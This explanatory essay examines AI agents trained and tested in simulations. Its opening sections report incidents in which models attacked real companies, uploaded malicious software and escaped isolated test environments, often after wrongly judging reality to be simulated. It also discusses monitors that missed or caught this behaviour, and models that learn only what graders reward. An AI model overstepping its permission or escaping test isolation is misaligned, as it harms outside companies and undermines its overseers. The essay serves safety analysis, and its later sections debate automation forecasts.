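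In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the recorded run and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but tended not to while pursuing the task.

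Anthropic closely examined two other cases. In one, an internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered its mistake. It may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued the attack in Anthropic's reruns. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, so a mistaken belief about what was real can't explain all of the incidents.

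Practising in simulations may have taught the models to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate did not rise during reinforcement learning, and the company could not identify a single cause. It also found no evidence that the models tried to hide evidence or had a goal beyond the assigned exercise. Anthropic reached these conclusions about its own models, and the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently.

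Other incidents followed a similar pattern. OpenAI had disclosed on July 21 that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AISI reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in a test where the model was deliberately given internet access. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

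### More realistic tests

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the newer models did this only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The test cannot show whether they would have stopped on the real internet, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the improvement carries over.

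Making tests more realistic would make it harder for an agent to recognise them, but could also make it harder to recognise real situations. Suppose an agent faces nine tests for every real situation, and certain signs appear in every real situation but only 10% of tests. An agent that sees those signs should think there is about a 53% chance that its situation is real. If designers improve the tests until 90% of them show the same signs, the chance falls to about 11%. An agent that behaves carefully only when it thinks the situation is real would then be careless more often in real use.

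### Tests built from real usage

Developers can instead build tests from records of real work, which avoids invented companies and implausible inboxes. But as with recorded websites, they have to simulate the response to any action not in the record. Real records also contain private information, and removing it could introduce new signs that the situation is artificial.

A sample of ordinary work may also contain too few of the situations that matter. Anthropic found the first three incidents, six runs in total, by searching about 141,000 records in which Claude might have had internet access. A random sample of 1,000 of those records would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. The records were mostly of security tests, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is even less likely in ordinary use. Records of real usage are therefore better for measuring common mistakes than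 for finding rare, severe ones. Designers have to construct the rare cases deliberately, and Anthropic had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Training agents to act as if consequences were real

Mistaking reality for a simulation does much less harm if an agent behaves the same way whatever it believes about its surroundings. Some evidence suggests that training can help. Anthropic found that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

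Reward-seeking could undermine this approach. A grader scores the model in simulated training, so the model may learn only that graders reward caution in simulations. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training can change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its goals. They cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

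Treating every action as real also has drawbacks. A security agent that refused to attack anything would be useless for testing defences, and a booking agent that stopped before every confirmation would never learn what happens next. It may be better to train agents to check whether they have permission than whether the target is real. A permitted exercise stays permitted if it turns out to involve a real system, and attacking an outside company is forbidden even if the agent suspects the company is fictional. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead far less often. Mythos 5 is a harder case, because a model that dismisses evidence that its situation is real might also dismiss the limits of its permission.

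Developers therefore also need safeguards that do not depend on the agent's judgement. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably caught the same behaviour in later tests. A monitor that reviewed the agent's reasoning afterwards would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because it accepted the model's claim to be working in a simulation.

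## The argument that much human work cannot be simulated

If skills transfer poorly from an inaccurate simulation, AI should improve fastest at tasks that developers can reproduce accurately. In November 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee used this idea to explain why AI was transforming programming and mathematics but not law, architecture or sales. Many people expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions by 2027 or 2028. Lee does not, and his argument has four premises:

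1. AI becomes superhuman at a task if developers can reproduce the task in training, as they did with Go, mathematics and programming.
2. Almost every white-collar profession involves dealing with other people and the wider world.
3. Other people and the wider world are almost impossible to simulate.
4. Skills that AI learns in simulated tasks do not make up for this.

He concludes that AI will be slow to replace workers in most professions. This conclusion depends on the last premise. If that premise is false, a model trained on mathematics and code might learn enough to do the remaining work.

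### Is a simulator necessary?

Lee's examples support the claim that accurate practice leads to superhuman skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Code that works in training will usually work elsewhere because programming languages have exact rules. The language Lean lets a computer check a mathematical proof.

But these examples cover individual tasks, and a profession contains many. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Similarly, a program can run exactly as written and still be one that nobody wants.

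Lee's conclusion also requires that AI have no quick way to learn other than simulation. His first premise, that every task developers can simulate will soon become easy for AI, doesn't by itself show that every other task will stay hard. For robots, Lee considers two alternatives, human demonstrations and trial and error after deployment, and finds both much slower and more expensive than simulation.

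Pretraining is another alternative to simulating people. The largest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, or word fragments, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). Much of that text records people arguing, negotiating and explaining things to each other, so a model could learn a lot from it about dealing with people without practising on a simulated person.

### Persuading real people

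*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on persuasion, a skill that depends entirely on another person. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with an AI or a human, without knowing which. Afterward, they rated their agreement again.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points below the AI's. In a separate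 experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave general models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 written instructions to persuade by providing information, and did not train them on simulated participants. The models' developers may have used simulated conversations in earlier training, but the result is still good evidence that AI can surpass experts at a task involving people without a dedicated simulator of those people.

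The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and tied with the coached debaters. So the superhuman part of the result may require little understanding of people, although matching elite debaters at human speed is itself impressive.

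The conversations were between strangers and lasted a median of 14 minutes. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The study therefore counts against the idea that all work with people is out of reach, but it doesn't cover work that depends on long relationships, such as keeping a sales client for ten years.

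### Simulated users

Developers already try to simulate people, usually by having a language model play the customer or user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people. Both groups brought the same 165 airline and shopping requests to the same customer-service agent.

The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers tended to give all their information at once and rarely expressed uncertainty. If the agent made a mistake, they tried something else instead of complaining. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than with real people. Learned world models of websites have a similar fault, since they tend to predict that an agent's action will have its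 intended result.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. The true difference between simulated and real customers may also be larger than measured, because the human participants were acting out a written scenario and were probably more patient than someone whose flight had really been cancelled.

A simulated person can be unrealistic and still be useful for training. To measure this, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant by reinforcement learning with different simulated users. They then had 283 people compare the results:

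| Simulated user in training | How often people preferred the trained assistant to the original |
|---|---|
| A general model told to play a user | 50.6% |
| The same model after further training on real users' messages | 58.1% |

Practice with the role-playing model raised the assistant's score in simulation but made no difference that people noticed. Practice with the model trained on real messages led to a modest improvement, so some of what an assistant learns from simulated people carries over to real ones.

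On a separate test built from real requests, the better simulator's advantage was largest in open-ended tasks, at 12.9 percentage points for creative writing. The difference was not statistically significant in mathematics and coding. This pattern fits Lee's argument, because the simulated person's realism mattered most where success depended on that person's wishes.

The same experiment suggests that simulated people can improve. When the simulator trained on real messages used a larger model, the assistant beat the original in 75.0% of comparisons on this test, up from 67.9% with a smaller model. Making the role-playing simulator larger brought no clear gain.

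However, real messages from one setting may not be enough to simulate people in another. UserLM-8B, an earlier simulator that also learned from real users' messages to chatbots, scored only 62.0 for resemblance to customers when Zhou and colleagues tested it. Its small size may partly explain the score, but people asking a chatbot for help also behave differently from people trying to change a flight. A developer who wants to simulate a law firm's clients may therefore need recordings of them, which law firms have good reasons to keep private.

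### Learning on the job

People usually learn a profession by doing it, and agents might do the same if they keep learning from real clients after deployment. On this view, Lee is right that simulators are inadequate but overstates how much that matters.

Real conversations can provide training data. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train more persuasive models.

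Agents could also pool their experience. Suppose 10,000 copies of a sales agent each hold 20 conversations a day. Together they hold 200,000 a day, which would take one salesperson about 40 years. If every copy can learn from all of these conversations, the lack of a simulator matters much less.

But running more copies of an agent doesn't make the results of a decision arrive sooner. If a customer decides within a week, the agents can try a new approach about 50 times a year. If a flaw in a contract emerges only in a dispute two years later, they can learn from the result and try again about five times in a decade, however many contracts they write. A simulator can shorten this wait. Figure, the company whose walking robot Lee uses as an example, said it collected years' worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours. Lee's argument is therefore more convincing for work with slow results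 than for all work that involves people.

Learning on the job also has practical problems. An agent has to be good enough to get hired before it can learn from the work, and its mistakes harm real clients. Companies may also refuse to let a developer combine their confidential records with those of competitors.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor."

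### More code, but few more releases

Some skills learned on simulated tasks carry over to other tasks. Training on programming improved one model's results on several unfamiliar tests, and training on office tasks made another model slightly better at programming. These gains are evidence against the premise that such skills are of little use elsewhere, but higher scores may not lead to an equal increase in finished work.

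Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this in programming, where Lee considers the gap between training and real work very small. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting three kinds of tool: automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

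| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits thus came with only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching the product. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight in a single step, a standard formula for finished output Y is:

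```
Y = (½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)
```

Here A is the amount of AI-assisted work and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing it to 2.8 raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise output by no more than 26%, unless people also did more or AI took over some of their work.

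Lee's argument cannot fully explain this result, because AI developers can simulate coding well. A profession can evidently change slowly for other reasons. If AI also changes law slowly, that alone will not show that poor simulation is the cause. But some of the steps that humans still do, such as deciding what customers want, are also hard to simulate, so the two explanations overlap.

The results do not establish a permanent limit, because the data run from 2022 to early 2026 and agents have improved since then. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, and developers chose whether to adopt AI, although Demirer and colleagues tried several corrections for this. Their data on four app marketplaces are consistent with the release figures. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

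### Robots as a test case

Lee borrowed his argument from robotics, so evidence from robots is a natural test of it. He doubts that general-purpose robots will be ready for widespread commercial use in the next few years, because most useful physical tasks are more like hammering than walking.

Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* is more optimistic about simulation. Vedder expects robot models to develop as language models did, first by imitating large amounts of recorded behaviour and then through reinforcement learning. Imitation alone leaves robots unreliable, and having people correct them on every new task would take too much work. Vedder therefore proposes reinforcement learning in conventional physics simulators built from real data, much like World Labs' reconstructed scenes.

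The first stage has already had some success. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on first-person recordings and data from remotely controlled robots. According to Vedder, the model can control robots on basic tasks without further training. The second stage is still a research plan. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulator that captures the properties a task depends on takes a lot of labour. If every new object needs its own careful reconstruction, simulation loses much of its cost advantage.

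Real robots are also starting to do the kind of handling that Lee considers difficult. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept in a factory, where the parts and surroundings vary much less than in a home. At that rate, the robot would still fail 40 times in 1,000 attempts, whereas *Fifty Failures a Day* puts the reliability that warehouses want at 99.9%, or one failure in 1,000.

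General language models can control a humanoid too, at least in simulation. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best and succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The result suggests that broad training can provide some control of a body. The test did not use a real robot, so it does not show how large the gap between simulated and real performance would be.

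AI could also change physical work without capable robots. Kaufman (2026), in *Teleoperated Humans*, expects computers to direct people, as navigation software already directs drivers, who still steer and watch the road. If a person handles tools such as hammers, nobody has to simulate them. AI could then change some jobs sooner than Lee forecasts, even if he is right about robots, although people would still do the work.

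### Patel's shorter forecast

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel agrees with much of Lee's description of the present. He says current AI is worse than people at almost everything and gets its best results in tasks with automatic checks. He disagrees about what happens next. AI research itself has many automatic checks, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If AI becomes superhuman at that research, it could invent better learning methods, and future models could use them to learn jobs that nobody can simulate.

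This argument seriously challenges Lee's because it accepts that most jobs are hard to simulate but reaches the opposite conclusion. Some evidence also supports its early steps. Patel cites the evaluation group METR, which spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the acceleration. New methods can also spread far beyond their original purpose. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

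Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that people must define a metric before they can improve on it, and that most of the difficulty is finding one a model can't exploit. Patel answered that good measures exist, including text prediction and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. But a model that does well on these may still be unable to learn a job over several months, and each direct test of that ability would take months. AI research could also hit a bottleneck like the one Demirer and colleagues found in software, with experiments or human decisions slowing the rest of the work.

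Other forecasters disagree about the speed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

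### Which observations would decide the question

Lee's forecast will have failed if law, sales and architecture change as much by the end of 2028 as programming has in the past two years. If they change less, the forecast will look right, but human bottlenecks, regulation or cost could be the reason instead of poor simulation.

A more direct test of Lee's explanation would train one agent with simulated clients based on recordings of real ones, train another with real clients for the same job, and compare how well they serve new clients. If the difference disappears as developers add recordings, Lee is wrong that people are almost impossible to simulate for that job. If it stops shrinking while still large, he is right about that job, and the progress of the agent trained with real clients would show how much simulation matters.

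A company could test whether an agent learns on the job by comparing its work in the first week with its work after six months, provided the developer doesn't replace the model in between. A large improvement in work whose results take a long time to appear, such as managing long projects, would be especially strong evidence against Lee's argument. Improvement in short sales chats would be weaker evidence, since AI already does well in short conversations.

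Software companies could test whether agents are held back mainly by human procedures or by missing skills by letting them review and release code as well as write it. If releases and use rise sharply and quality holds up, the procedures were the main limit. If defects increase or nobody wants the new products, the agents still lack skills that people were supplying through those procedures.

Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI-controlled robots will be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If they can, that would count against Lee's timetable, but whether it also counts against his explanation would depend on how the robots were trained. A robot that learned mostly in reconstructed simulations would show that soft objects can be simulated well enough. If it learned mostly from human demonstrations, Lee could be right about simulators but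 wrong about how slow the alternatives are.

Patel's forecast depends on whether faster AI research makes models better at work that has no automatic checks. If AI research keeps accelerating through 2028 but models still cannot learn to edit Patel's videos, his argument will have failed at the step where it differs from Lee's.
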